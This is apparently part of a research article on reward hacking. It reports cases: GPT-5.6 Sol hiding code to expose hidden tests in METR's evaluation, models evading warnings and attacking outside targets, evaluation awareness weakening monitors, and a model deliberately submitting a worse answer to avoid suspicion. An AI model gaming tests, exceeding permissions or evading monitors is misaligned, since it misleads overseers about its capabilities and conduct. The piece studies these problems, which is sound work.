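METR (2026) had a more basic difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

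METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

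A made-up example shows why it matters so much how cheating is counted. Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, all honestly. In ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, it passes four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. METR's method fits a logistic curve, in which the log odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

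| How cheating counts | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval | Success on 16-hour tasks in the example | Time horizon in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 40% | 8.5 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 57% | 33 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given | 70% | about 1,250 hours |

In the example, three attempts are enough to multiply the estimate by nearly 150. When a model succeeds on more than half of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any task it attempted, so the estimate depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the data. METR's upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

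Discarding the cheating may look like a neutral compromise, but it isn't. If the model cheats mainly when it's stuck, the discarded attempts would mostly have been failures, and leaving them out makes it look too capable. If it also cheats when it could have done the work, counting those attempts as failures makes it look too weak. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. From other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it concludes that GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

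The three estimates score the same attempts under different rules. The first counts cheating as success, which treats passing the test as the goal. Another counts it as failure, which measures what METR wanted to know. The third discards attempts that involved cheating. This left no data for several informative long tasks, so every attempt at them must have involved cheating. On the long tasks, the model's behaviour fits the goal of getting the task marked as passed much better than the goal of solving it within the rules.

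But these results don't show that training brought the policy close to the maximum of any score. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol after it was trained, so METR's scores didn't change the model's parameters. The model looked for these routes because of its earlier training, or because of how that training led it to read METR's instructions. METR thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can also affect how often models cheat. METR can't tell from the results whether OpenAI's training rewarded similar tricks or rewarded passing tests that usually required doing the work.

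### Do newer models game less?

Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's newer models showed less improvement. Anthropic's next generations seem to have continued in the same direction. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates on impossible tasks. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.)

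| Task | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | No added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding problems | Tells the model not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Tells the model not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The coding rates are consistent with as few as 40 attempts each, in which case the difference without the added instruction would be only three attempts. The newer model's response to being told not to hack is more striking, especially on the computer tasks, where the same instruction seems to have made Opus 4.6 slightly worse.

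The largest reported fall is between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gave models very difficult cybersecurity problems, with an easier but unauthorised way to get the answer planted in the surrounding system. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in none. (OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48% and 0% for what seems to be the same test.) Astra solved only 1.3% of the problems legitimately, so the fall didn't come from an improved ability to solve them without cheating.

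Some of the system card's other tests show smaller improvements. When a warning or access barrier blocked a task, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also used simulated tools to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135% of tasks) and 34 times for Astra (0.063%). It also flagged milder misbehaviour, including reward hacking, less often for Astra, although Astra searched for credentials more often.

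OpenAI says that in training it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up in other tasks, but that it did not build training tasks to match the planted-target test. If so, the effect of the penalty carried over to a new situation. OpenAI also gave the model many worked examples of its behaviour guidelines, and changed both the pretraining data and the grading in reinforcement learning. Because it made so many changes at once, these results don't show which of them mattered.

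The same system card also reports less encouraging results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that affected its actions.

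Astra also seems to notice tests more often. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol after excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness. In Apollo Research's own tests of deception and sabotage, Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of attempts at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not much evidence either way.

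The monitor in the replayed tasks relied partly on each model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitor detected less of the misbehaviour. This is less of a concern for the planted-target result, because an attack is visible in the model's actions. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had called the model's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would detect more serious misbehaviour. METR added that if a later model visibly misbehaved much less, that could be a reason for more concern, because the model might have learned to evade detection.

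Gaming shows no simple trend with model capability either. According to Rogero's summary of the studies, Cursor found that more capable models generally game more, except among GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern, except among Claude models, while a third benchmark, *SpecBench*, found that more capable models game less. The exceptions suggest that the rate of gaming depends heavily on how each company trains its models. Rogero also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which reinforcement learning after pretraining was associated with more gaming.

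### Sorting the cases by cause

A model that games a test may do so for at least four reasons:

- its training reward was flawed, and training optimised it well;
- it learned a goal, such as making tests pass, that matched what the designers wanted in training but not later;
- its training discouraged gaming but didn't remove it;
- it pursues the score itself.

| Case | Best-supported cause | What remains open |
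|---|---|---|
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Flawed reward, well optimised | Little, because OpenAI could examine the reward model |
| GPT-5 on impossible tests | Goal carried over from training | Whether training rewarded the same tricks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests | Goal carried over, or pursuit of the score | Which of the two |
| Astra working round warnings | Incomplete optimisation | Whether the penalties covered such cases |
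| Claude Opus 4.1's "backward compatibility" | Gaming, or an honest misunderstanding | Which of the two |
| Late o3 checkpoint | Pursuit of the score | Whether it wants a good grade for its own sake |

Developers who have the training records can identify a flawed reward by checking whether the gamed answers earned reward, closing the loophole, and seeing whether the behaviour declines. Alibaba's Qwen team did something like this when it trained a coding model with and without a block on certain ways of using GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Rogero takes the comparison as some evidence that successful cheating reinforces itself in training. With the block in place, the agents tried other commands. Researchers who can only query the finished model can't run this check, so they can't tell whether training rewarded a trick or the model worked it out for itself.

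Incomplete optimisation is just as hard to establish from outside. Astra's training penalised cheating, so more training might stop it working round warnings, as it did in 19% of attempts. But the penalty applied only to cheating that the graders noticed. If they tended to miss this sort, the reward was flawed and more training could make the problem worse.

The hardest distinction is between an agent that has learned the goal of passing tests and one that pursues the score. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the agents' apparent interest in how the scorer worked during July's Hugging Face incident. That interest fits pursuit of the score, but an agent that only wanted its task marked as complete would have the same reason to study the scorer.

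GPT-5 nearly stopped cheating on the short problems when the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests, but this doesn't show whether it pursues its score. A model that follows instructions would be expected to behave this way, and a model that pursues its score might do the same if it inferred from the prompt that the grader would penalise cheating.

A model's written reasoning only partly reveals whether it is aiming at the grader. Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts in tests designed to reveal this, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came without any explicit reasoning about a grader. They also cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model got unauthorised access to the right answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution,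 because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model seems to have been concerned with what a checker would think, since a policy that simply maximised its score would have submitted the perfect answers.

The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3, which changes what a model believes about its grader, could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that the grader runs the tests, and another on documents saying that the grader reads the code and ignores the tests. A model whose goal is to make tests pass should hardcode answers in both cases, while a model that pursues its score should do so only in the first. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol concentrated on what the model can do, so it does not answer this question.

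The answer affects what developers should do. They can repair a flawed test and add training tasks in which passing the tests and doing the work require different behaviour. But if a model pursues its score, penalising it for cheating may only teach it what the grader checks. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training could change the model's beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings without changing what it pursues. The model would then behave well where it expects a check but could still cheat where it doesn't.
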